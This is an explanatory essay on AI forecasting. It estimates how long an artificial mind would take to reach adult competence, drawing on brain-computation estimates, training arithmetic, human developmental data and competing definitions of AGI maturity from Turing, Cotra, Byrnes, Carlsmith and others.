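# How long an artificial mind would take to mature on hardware less efficient than the human brain

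## The question and the quantities that decide it

An artificial mind matures when it goes from being able to do nothing to being able to do most of what a competent adult can do. Today's leading AI systems develop in roughly this way. Engineers build a program that can learn, then give it an enormous amount of experience, most of it text. The human brain is the usual yardstick for how long this should take, because it reaches general competence in two or three decades on about 20 watts. Computers use far more energy to do comparable work, and current learning methods seem to need far more experience, but these disadvantages don't always mean that a machine would need much longer than a person. Depending on the assumptions, it could take a few days or thousands of years. Part of this range comes from people meaning different things by "less efficient", and part comes from disagreement over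 what counts as competent.

### Turing's child machine

The comparison between a new machine and an educated person goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", he called it "quite unfair" to expect a machine "straight from the factory" to compete with a university graduate, because "the graduate has had contact with human beings for twenty years or more". During those years, teachers had deliberately changed the graduate's behaviour, and other people had changed it without trying to. Turing thought an infant's cortex was an "unorganised machine" that training organises. As evidence, he argued that English and French speakers differ in language because of what they have heard, not because their brains developed differently.

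In the same report, Turing compares nerves with electronic circuits. Nerves are compact, do not wear out and use very little energy. The one advantage of electronic circuits is speed, but he thought it was so large that it might outweigh all the others. The same trade-off largely decides how long an artificial mind would take to mature, because a machine could use far more energy than a brain and still finish its education sooner.

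*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* notes that the report stayed unpublished in Turing's lifetime. The idea reached the public through his 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". In it, Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a human in typed conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, about sixty programmers could finish it in fifty years. He proposed a quicker method, which was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He assumed, as a first approximation, that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. He also observed that the parts of a computer corresponding to nerve cells ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which left a margin for losses of speed elsewhere.

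Turing did not connect those last two remarks, which are in tension. In a talk of about 1951 he imagined a schoolmaster educating the machine through a typewriter keyboard, and argued that education was the way to get "a reasonably intelligent machine within a reasonably short space of time". But faster circuits in the machine do not make the schoolmaster type faster, so if the lessons have to come from a person, in order, the thousandfold margin saves very little time.

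### Training, running and the units of both

This education is now called training. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), explains it with photographs of cats and dogs. A neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, starts in a random state. It guesses what a picture shows, and the training procedure then adjusts the strengths of its connections to make a correct answer more likely on similar pictures. After perhaps a million labelled pictures, the network can tell cats from dogs. The connection strengths are the network's parameters, and a training run is the whole process from the random start to the finished model.

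Unlike training, running a model leaves its parameters fixed while it turns an input into an answer. A developer pays for training once and for running every time someone uses the model. The time a machine takes to mature depends on training, but the computation needed to run the model also matters, because a learner has to run to have any experience to learn from.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The computation needed for a training run is a total in FLOP, while a computer's speed is a rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because the numbers are so large, most comparisons are in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

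Brains do not do floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain is an estimate of equivalent computation. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that the exact timing of signals and a neuron's chemical surroundings can both affect what the neuron does, and that neither has an obvious counterpart in arithmetic. It adopts the figure that the researcher Joe Carlsmith settled on in 2020, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is uncertain by orders of magnitude but is a convenient round number for examples.

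We need two measures of time. Calendar time is the time that passes in the world while the machine trains. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person would have in one second, however long the machine takes to process it. In an example repeated by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, a person reads three or four words a second, so one subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. If a model processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second on a computer with a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s, it goes through about a thousand subjective seconds in each calendar second and does about as much computation per subjective second as a person does.

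A learner's speed is therefore the hardware's FLOP/s divided by the FLOP the learner needs for each subjective second. Steven Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), gives the simplest case, in which thirty subjective years at ten times human speed take three calendar years.

### Three things people call efficiency

A brain may use energy, computation or experience more efficiently than a computer does, and these three advantages have quite different effects on how long an artificial mind would take to mature.

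Energy per operation, the most familiar of these quantities, is where the brain's 20 watts matter. Byrnes assumes a chip that performs 5 × 10⁹ operations per joule, but later added that the true figure may be a good deal worse. At the assumed efficiency, the hardware would draw 200 kilowatts to match a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten thousand times the brain's power. At Byrnes's price of about $20 an hour, running it for thirty years would cost a little over $5 million. The extra power would not slow the learner, because a machine that does the same operations at the same rate takes the same time however much power it draws.

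Poor energy efficiency can still delay maturity indirectly, by limiting how much hardware can run. With only 20 kilowatts available, the same chips would compute at a tenth of the brain's rate, and the learner would run at a tenth of human speed. The energy gap therefore affects only the electricity bill until power runs short, after which it also adds years to maturation.

Computation per unit of learning is the number of operations a learner uses to learn a given lesson from a given experience. If a machine needs ten operations where a brain needs the equivalent of one, its training takes ten times as much computation and, on the same hardware, ten times as long. Adding chips can make up the difference. Byrnes concludes that a machine might need less computation than the brain if it used the brain's learning method directly, without imitating its cells. Byrnes's example is a circuit of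 about thirty neurons that sends a wave of activity around a loop. Simulating every neuron would take a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer could get the same rhythm from one line of code that computes a sine wave. Doing the same for learning depends on someone discovering the brain's method.

Sample efficiency is the usual name for how much experience a learner needs to pick up a given skill. A learner with poor sample efficiency has to see, read or try more. This shortfall can add more calendar time than any other, because extra experience always requires extra computation and may also require waiting for events in the world that happen at their own pace. Running a business for more days can add waiting time, for example, while reading more pages of text only adds data to process.

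Keeping these apart prevents the common error of counting the same inefficiency twice. In Byrnes's energy example, the estimate above of 200 kilowatts to match a brain already reflects the inefficiency of chips. It would therefore be a mistake to raise it to 200 megawatts by reasoning that human inventions are generally a thousand times less efficient than biological ones. Byrnes thinks forecasters make a similar mistake when they translate a brain's computation into FLOP and then multiply the result on the ground that engineers do worse than nature.

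*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, shows how easily the question arises. It starts from a brain at about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year and raises this to 10²⁴, on the ground that the brain is highly efficient. If that means efficient with energy, the increase does not belong in a count of operations. If it means that machines need more operations to do the same thinking, it does. (The adjustment there concerns the cost of running AI on the hardest tasks, not of training it.)

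Byrnes's warning seems right about energy, but the low sample efficiency of current models is another argument for a multiplier. Many models already train on orders of magnitude more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and converting the brain's computation into FLOP doesn't account for that difference. Byrnes removes the difference by assuming a future algorithm that learns as the brain does.

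### From experience to calendar time

The size of the training run comes from a multiplication:

total computation = brain rate × subjective seconds × inefficiency factor

The brain rate is in FLOP/s, and the subjective seconds are those of a human upbringing. The inefficiency factor multiplies two of the ratios above: how much more computation the machine needs than a brain per subjective second, and how much more experience it needs in total. A machine that needs ten times the computation per subjective second and a hundred times the experience has an inefficiency factor of 1,000. The calculation does not include energy. If the subjective seconds are instead the machine's own, the factor should exclude the extra experience, which would otherwise be counted twice.

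Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) uses the same kind of multiplication. She wrote it at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to estimate when training a "transformative" AI, one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, might become affordable. Her main calculation multiplies the FLOP per subjective second by the number of subjective seconds of training to get the total training FLOP. She assumes that the model needs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because the network designs of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls her framework the most mechanistically rigorous approach to the problem. It also reports critics' objections that biological comparisons may miss the computation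 that matters for intelligence and that better algorithms could make the estimates obsolete. Both objections concern the inefficiency factor in the multiplication above, which nobody has measured for a machine that does not exist yet.

A total in FLOP is not yet a length of time. Two separate limits turn it into one:

calendar time ≥ the larger of (total computation ÷ available rate) and (unavoidable sequence ÷ achievable speed-up)

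The throughput limit is the total computation divided by the rate at which the hardware can perform it, assuming every chip stays busy. Doubling the number of chips halves this limit. The serial limit is the length, in subjective time, of the longest sequence of steps that must happen one after another, divided by the number of subjective seconds the learner gets through per calendar second. Adding chips shortens the serial limit only if they make a single learner run faster, and they stop doing so once data transfer between chips limits the speed. More chips also can't shorten waits for something outside the computer, such as a robot arm or a person's reply. Real training runs take longer than either limit because hardware breaks down and experiments fail, so the formula gives a minimum.

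The serial limit comes up in one of Cotra's footnotes. Some skills may have a long horizon length, meaning that the learner finds out whether it did well only after much subjective time. At the top of her range, the horizon is about 10⁹ subjective seconds, so a single attempt at human speed would last about thirty years. She therefore expects that such a model would have to produce thousands of outputs a second, compared with between one every ten seconds and ten a second at human speed. A thousandfold speed-up would cut each attempt to about twelve days.

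A small example shows how the two limits work together. The learner needs what a person needs, which is thirty years of experience at 10¹⁵ FLOP per subjective second, with an inefficiency factor of 1. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP. On a machine that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of the brain's rate, each subjective second takes ten calendar seconds and the education takes about 300 years.

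A larger machine can shorten this time. With ten times the chips, the learner learns as fast as a human child and matures in thirty years. With a thousand times the chips, the throughput limit falls to about four months. But if no arrangement of chips can run a single mind at more than ten times human speed, the serial limit keeps the total at three years.

The other option is to divide the experience among copies. A hundred copies of the learner, each on its own slow machine, could each go through a different hundredth of the thirty years and then pool what they had learned. This would take three years and the same total computation. It works only if the lessons can be merged into one mind, and only for experience that does not depend on what came before. Suppose ten of the thirty years have to come in order because each stage builds on the last. Those ten years would take a century on the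 slow machines, however many copies there were.

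## What counts as mature

The thirty years in the last example stood for the upbringing of a competent adult, but some AI forecasters would set the threshold for maturity elsewhere. Some would call a machine mature as soon as it can learn whatever a person can learn, perhaps at the level of a gifted teenager. Others would wait until it does original science, or until it does most of the world's work for no more than people charge. These standards require different amounts of experience, and the last also depends on the price of the work, which more experience does not lower.

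### Six standards

In the literal sense, a mind is mature when its brain has finished developing. In people, this seems to happen after legal adulthood. *Topological turning points across the human lifespan* (Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues, 2025) puts the end of the brain's adolescent phase at about age 32. Brain development would be an odd test for a machine, since engineers usually fix a network's layout before training starts, but it gives an age for the human side of the comparison.

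Maturity could also be set much earlier, at the point where a system learns well but still knows little. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, described such a system to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He imagined producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which would know very little on release and then learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

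Patel contrasted this with the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) he remembered from OpenAI's charter, an AI that can do every job a human can do. Strictly speaking, no adult meets even a milder standard, the ability to hold most jobs, because a person trains for one job and could have trained for many others instead. Reaching that one job takes about 18 years if school is enough preparation. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates that it takes roughly 30 years for complex cognitive and skilled work.

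Cotra measures the time a person takes to reach their peak ability to work. She assumes this takes an intelligent human about a billion seconds, or 32 years, from infancy. The figure is round, and she cites no data for it.

Byrnes requires far more talent. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he defines a human-level AI as one that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human intervention. Hardly any individual does either of these things at any age, so his standard describes an exceptional adult or a group of capable ones.

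Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also consider cost. They were entering an essay contest on the chance of AGI by 2043, and the organisers wanted AI that could do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set human cost at $25 an hour, a deliberately generous figure above the 90th percentile of human labour income. It has to cover the computation, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the cost of training. Even so, a machine as intelligent as a person, which advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers, would not qualify if it needed outsized computing resources. Self-driving vehicles that had taken over every driving job would not qualify either, because driving is only one kind of work.

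| Standard | Who uses it | Human age | Subjective seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able learner | Sutskever, speaking to Patel | 15 | 4.7 × 10⁸ |
| Working adult | OpenAI's charter, as Patel recalls it, but for every job | 18 to 30, for one job | 5.7 × 10⁸ to 9.5 × 10⁸ |
| Finished brain | A biological milestone, from Mousley and colleagues | about 32 | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| Peak productivity | Cotra | about 32 | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
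| Original science | Byrnes | 30 to 40, often later | 9.5 × 10⁸ to 1.3 × 10⁹, often more |
| Nearly all work at human cost | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 20 to 30 years of learning per complex occupation | 6.3 × 10⁸ to 9.5 × 10⁸ for each |

The counts in seconds start at birth and include sleep. The ages for original science are a rough guide based on Nobel laureates, because von Neumann is a single case.

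### When people reach their peak

The figure of 32 for the brain comes from scans that trace the fibres connecting its regions. Mousley and colleagues analysed scans of 3,802 people, from newborns to 90-year-olds. They calculated twelve properties of each brain's network, including global efficiency, which is high when a signal can get from any region to any other in few steps. They then reduced the averages for each age to three dimensions, in 968 slightly different ways, and looked for the ages at which development changed direction. These turning points clustered around 9, 32, 66 and 83, and the one at about 32 was the strongest when they combined their analyses. Several trends reversed at about that age, and global efficiency peaked at 29.

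Some of the twelve properties kept changing in the same direction until age 90, though, so a bend does not mean that the brain has stopped developing. The position of the bends also depended partly on the type of curve the researchers fitted. The agreement with Cotra's 32 years is a coincidence, since she had picked her billion seconds five years earlier. More importantly, the scans cannot show whether anyone needs a fully developed brain to do a job well.

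Hunting gives a more direct answer because the catch measures the work. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) used about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites to estimate how skill changes with age. The average hunter peaks at 33, but he already has 89% of his maximum skill at 18 and doesn't fall below that level again until after 56. The last 11% therefore takes 15 years to gain.

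The estimate for 18-year-olds is shakier than the size of the sample suggests. Only 7% of the observations come from people under 20, according to *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, and more than 60% come from one people, the Aché of Paraguay. The average age of peak skill also ranges from about 24 at two of the sites to 45 at another. But *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* (2026) offers some support for the estimate, citing research in which the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, had acquired most of their skills by age 20.

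Mental abilities peak at different ages, so tests of them don't give a single age of maturity. Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine, in *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (2015), combined the scores of 48,537 people who took short tests online with the published norms for standard IQ and memory tests. Raw processing speed peaked at 18 or 19, according to MIT News' *The rise and fall of cognitive skills*. Short-term memory improved until about 25 and began to drop around 35. People were best at judging other people's emotions in their 40s or 50s, and vocabulary kept growing until the late 60s or early 70s.

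Other data sets show a similar spread but different ages. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* puts the peak of executive function, the group of abilities behind planning and self-control, at 22 and that of working memory at 34. In the norms for a recent IQ test, which *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (2025) analyses, verbal comprehension peaks between 45 and 54. Yet in *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* (2026), which pools data on 14,389 adults followed over time, a group of abilities that includes language declines from the early 30s. Some of the conflict may come from method, because comparing people of different ages at one time mixes the effects of ageing with differences between generations, such as years of schooling.

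Schooling also seems to affect when performance peaks. In *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?*, performance peaked at 17 among people who had stopped at high school and at 22 among those with a bachelor's degree, both close to the usual age of graduation. If studying raises the scores, part of the human timetable reflects how societies arrange education rather than how fast a brain can learn, and that part need not apply to a machine.

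Original science comes later still, and the typical age for it has risen. The Kellogg School of Management (2011) summarises a study of Nobel laureates in three scientific fields from 1901 to 2008. Before 1905, about two-thirds of the winners did their prize-winning work before they were 40, and about a fifth before they were 30. By 2000, almost nobody did it before 30, and in physics only 19% did it by 40. *Age and Scientific Genius*, by Jones, Reedy and Weinberg, likewise reports that great scientific output usually peaks in middle age, and that the average age has risen substantially since the early twentieth century. Human brains can't have slowed down that much in a hundred years. At least part of the rise must come from changes in science itself, or in how scientists train and work, so biology alone doesn't fix how much experience a discovery takes.

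The latest peak depends on what is counted. Gignac (2025), in *Worried about turning 60?*, reports that overall psychological functioning peaks between 55 and 60, based on an index in which he and Marcin Zajenkowski weighted abilities and personality traits by their importance in real life. The Stanford Center on Longevity explains that the peak comes late when the index includes things that build up with experience, such as financial literacy and moral reasoning, alongside mental ability. An index weighted mainly towards quick reasoning would peak much earlier. PsyPost's *When do humans reach their psychological peak?* notes that the data come mostly from people in Western, industrialised countries, measured at a single point in time.

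All these curves also describe creatures that acquire their abilities in roughly the same order, which a machine need not follow. Vocabulary is among the first things a language model picks up, though it is among the last to peak in a person. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than the models of the time did, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make their mistakes. He described a model that fixed one bug by introducing a second, then fixed the second by bringing back the first. A single "mental age" would therefore hide that a machine can be well past a human adult on one measure and behind a teenager on another.

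### Working things out, or already knowing

A machine could count as mature when it can learn a job or only when it can do one, and stating maturity as an age leaves this open. Byrnes firmly favors the ability to learn as the standard. In *Foom & Doom 1* he points out that the world's eight billion people share basically one brain design. With that design, unmodified, people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has any straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. They couldn't have started with a stock of knowledge about rockets, because none existed. Byrnes also imagines someone operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot. The person works out how to use it and gets much better within a few hours, without anyone first running a research project or breeding a new kind of human. Byrnes expects a single AGI design to take up new work in the same way.

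Sutskever takes a similar view. He told Patel that a human being is not an AGI if the term means a system that can already do everything, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continuing to learn. He thinks two historical accidents led people to picture AGI as a finished mind that already knows every job. The first was that people coined "general" AI as a contrast to narrow programs that could, for example, only play chess. The second was that more pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text, improved models at nearly everything at once.

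He also gives an example of how finished skill can mislead. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel guesses that the second will have the better career, and Sutskever agrees. A contest after all that practice would not show the important difference, that the second student got most of the way there on a hundredth of the experience. Sutskever thought the models of late 2025 were like the first student, only more so.

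A learner who can't yet do the job is not mature for any practical purpose. Nobody would let a 15-year-old practise medicine, however gifted. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine that by 2043 engineers have systems exactly as good as people at learning and generalising. People become chemists and lawyers through 20 to 30 years of practice in which each step builds on the one before. If the machines had to learn in the same way and at the same pace, machine chemists and lawyers would not arrive until 2073. To have them by 2043, someone would have to invent a faster way of teaching them, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give that a 40% chance.

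The organisers' definition of AGI could mean either a system that can learn jobs quickly or one that already does them. They asked for AI that people can "quickly and affordably" train to do nearly all valuable tasks, which suggests the first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took it to mean systems already at work on a large scale, because the organisers cared about threats to human survival. They argue that some of these threats would require only a single extraordinary feat, such as designing a catastrophic weapon, and that neither the system's price nor the range of its other skills would then matter. Other threats would come from machines doing ordinary work in bulk, which requires systems that are already trained and affordable. The right standard therefore depends on what the forecast is for.

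The two sides also have a factual disagreement about how long an able learner takes to become a competent worker. If it takes hours or months, the dispute is mostly about words. Human examples range from hours to years. Sutskever mentions that teenagers can learn to drive after about ten hours of practice, and Patel estimates that a new researcher at Sutskever's company becomes useful on balance in about six months. Going from teenager to chemist takes about fifteen years.

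The quick cases depend on long preparation. Sutskever thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, so the ten hours come on top of years of learning to see and, he adds, whatever evolution built in. This also makes it hard to separate learning ability completely from experience. Byrnes believes that the human cortex starts out as a more or less uniform learning algorithm in a random state. If so, a newborn already has the general-purpose design, but nobody would call a newborn mature. An able learner has already learned a great deal, including how to read, follow an explanation and notice its own mistakes. Sutskever's figure of 15 years is an illustration of how much, not a measurement.

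It seems right to call a machine ready for a particular job when it can do the work. It is still worth estimating separately when the machine becomes an able learner, because after that it needs only training for particular jobs. How long that training takes depends on whether the machine can get the experience faster than a person could.

### How far the choice moves the estimate

The choice of human age changes the answer little. Cotra's 32-year-old has lived slightly more than twice as many subjective seconds as a 15-year-old, a 40-year-old scientist 2.7 times as many, and Gignac's 60-year-old four times as many. Total computation changes by the same factors, which are small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's rate of computation.

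Breadth makes a much bigger difference. Suppose there are a thousand occupations, and a person needs eighteen years of general upbringing plus another twelve for each occupation. One machine chemist needs thirty subjective years. A system that can do all thousand jobs needs the eighteen shared years plus twelve thousand more, or about 3.8 × 10¹¹ subjective seconds, nearly 400 times Cotra's billion. The true figure would be lower, because a chemist and a pharmacist learn many of the same things. Copies could also divide the extra years among themselves, although the developer would still have to pay for all twelve thousand. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe training one AI as far as high school, then sending copies to college to study different subjects.

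The condition about price can matter even more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated in 2023 that a human-level AGI might cost about $1 million an hour to run on the chips then available, 40,000 times their limit of $25. They expected hardware to become at most a hundred times more cost-efficient within fifteen years. At that pace, a 40,000-fold fall would take about 35 years, unless better software reduced the computation needed. Until then, a machine with a complete education and every skill of a human professional would still fail the test on price alone. They give a 60% chance that someone will invent the necessary algorithms by 2043, but only a 0.4% chance of AGI that meets the whole standard, including the price limit, by then.

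That million dollars depends on an unusually high estimate of how much the brain computes, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Byrnes strongly disagrees with that estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. Such a machine costs well under a dollar an hour to own and run. If Byrnes is right, the computation for a machine worker would be affordable almost as soon as the worker was competent, and only the price of robot bodies would remain in question.

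Byrnes also suggests that a more demanding standard could take less computation. When he wrote, the median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that running a human-level AGI would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after one was first demonstrated. He thinks this is at least 3,000 times too high. He speculates that one explanation is that the Metaculus test is much easier to pass than his own. A much larger version of the language models of the time might pass it by brute force, using a huge amount of hardware. He believes that matching von Neumann would take new ideas about how to learn, and that a machine built on those ideas could be far smaller.

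## How much the brain computes and how far computers fall short

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a human-level machine to cost about a million dollars an hour, while Byrnes thought it could probably run on a gaming computer. Most of that difference comes from how much they think a brain computes. Published figures run from 10¹³ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, so the highest is a hundred million times the lowest. No instrument can measure the rate directly, and forecasters usually build it up from three numbers:

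brain rate = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

Estimates of the number of synapses differ by about a factor of ten. The other two numbers account for most of the disagreement.

### Counting signals

A synapse is a connection through which one neuron, or nerve cell, influences another. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse called a spike along its fibre. At each synapse the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

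Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, starts with about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. He thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. He then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. One FLOP is enough for the simplest model, in which a signal nudges the receiving neuron by some fixed amount, and 100 leaves room for complications. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with 10¹⁵ as his central figure.

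This budget also has to cover the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. Divided among 10¹¹ neurons, it comes to between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s each. The top of that range is enough to run a standard set of equations describing a neuron's electrical behaviour, though Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think these equations unnecessarily detailed. The budget must cover learning as well, and he thinks it plausibly does, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He guesses that the brain's other signals, such as some chemical messengers, add little to the total because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

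Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many would be enough to build another, though a better design might need far fewer. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He consulted more than 30 experts, but his own training is in philosophy. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

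Byrnes argues for a lower estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses, because he traces the higher count to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that treats every neuron like the heavily connected cells of the cortex. He also thinks neurons spike closer to once every ten seconds than once a second. He is comfortable with one FLOP per signal, since one account of how a cortical neuron combines its inputs amounts to "some ANDs and ORs". These assumptions give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

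Byrnes would then divide by roughly another hundred, because a machine needs less computation if it runs the brain's learning method without simulating neurons. To show how much extra computation exact copying can take, he mentions a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo, a games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. The imitation struggled on a 3-gigahertz computer, although rougher ones had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Byrnes therefore calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. The example shows that savings of this size occur in computing, but not how large the saving would be for a brain, and Byrnes says he offers the factor of a hundred without justification.

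Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from an estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and raise it by five orders of magnitude, to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP/s. Two of these orders come from timing. They argue that a neuron computes the whole time it is deciding whether to fire, so counting only the spikes is like estimating the size of a file by counting only its 1s. Since a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, they count 100 decisions a second, where Carlsmith counts at most one spike a second. The other three orders come from the complexity of a single neuron. They cite Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to predict the signals of one pyramidal neuron, a common type of brain cell. The network needed about 1,000 artificial neurons and hundreds of thousands of parameters.

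Silent neurons do work, as the timing argument holds, but that probably doesn't justify multiplying the whole total by 100. A synapse adds nothing new when no signal arrives, so a program could update the 10¹¹ neurons at every step and skip most of the 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith's upper estimate of a million FLOP/s per neuron already covers 100 decisions a second at 10,000 FLOP each.

The argument from complexity is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith notes that the same experiment could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the size of the network shows how much arithmetic one method needed to copy a neuron closely. Much of what it copied may not affect how well a person thinks, and there may be ways to copy the rest with less computation. It seems better to treat 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s as what a cautious imitation might need than as a best guess at what a mind requires.

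### Starting from what the brain does

Another way to estimate the brain's total computation is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up. Carlsmith tries this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations a second. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, cells, connections or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and scaling up the newer networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Together these estimates span eight orders of magnitude, so this method can't rule out much.

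Comparing the visual cortex with an image-recognition network narrows the range slightly. A small network can sort a photograph into one of 1,000 categories with about 10⁹ FLOP, and people recognise around ten images a second, so matching that rate would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. He then multiplies by 100 because people still recognise things better than the network does, which implies 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He describes both assumptions as "very made-up". Even so, to reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s with the same share of the brain, he would have to multiply by between one million and ten million instead of 100.

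*Brain performance in TEPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures communication instead of counting operations, because moving information is often the main difficulty in large computers and may be in brains too. The unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS), comes from a supercomputer test. The computer searches a huge random network of points and links, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. If a signal crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain's score is its number of synapses, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, times 0.1 to 2 signals a second, or 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer in the November 2014 rankings managed 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just above the low end of the brain's range.

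The comparison leaves out communication inside neurons and relies on the assumption that a spike carries about as much information as one step of the search. The brain's network also has a different shape, with several thousand links per neuron against 32 per point in the test. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little because the work depends mainly on the number of links.

AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. Carlsmith reports that applying this ratio to the brain's estimated TEPS gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in those machines, and there is little reason to expect the same balance in a brain, which does both in the same tissue. The original TEPS figure is more useful because it sets a minimum for any computer that simulates the brain signal by signal.

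Together, these estimates suggest a figure between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is a sensible middle value, though no measurement rules out a much higher one.

### Operations per joule

A watt is a joule per second, so dividing a rate in FLOP/s by the power in watts gives the number of operations per joule. A brain running on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule if it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 5 × 10¹⁸ if it does the equivalent of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

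Nvidia's Rubin, a leading AI chip of 2026, can perform up to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, according to the maker's specifications, which Wccftech lists. It draws about 2.3 kilowatts on the higher of its two power settings, according to Hashrate Index. That comes to 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, which the table compares with each estimate for the brain.

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Brain's efficiency relative to Rubin | Power Rubin chips would need to match it |
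|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure from Carlsmith and Byrnes | 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 times | 6 watts |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² | 3 times | 58 watts |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 29 times | 580 watts |
| AI Impacts, converted from TEPS | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 290 to 8,600 times | 6 to 170 kilowatts |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2,900 times | 58 kilowatts |
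| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 million times | 58 megawatts |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 29 million times | 580 megawatts |

Depending on the estimate of the brain's computation, the Rubin chip is therefore either somewhat better than a brain or tens of millions of times worse. At Carlsmith's central figure, a quarter of one Rubin could match a human brain's arithmetic. It would also use far less power than the 200 kilowatts implied by Byrnes's older assumption of 5 × 10⁹ operations per joule, because Rubin is about 350 times as efficient.

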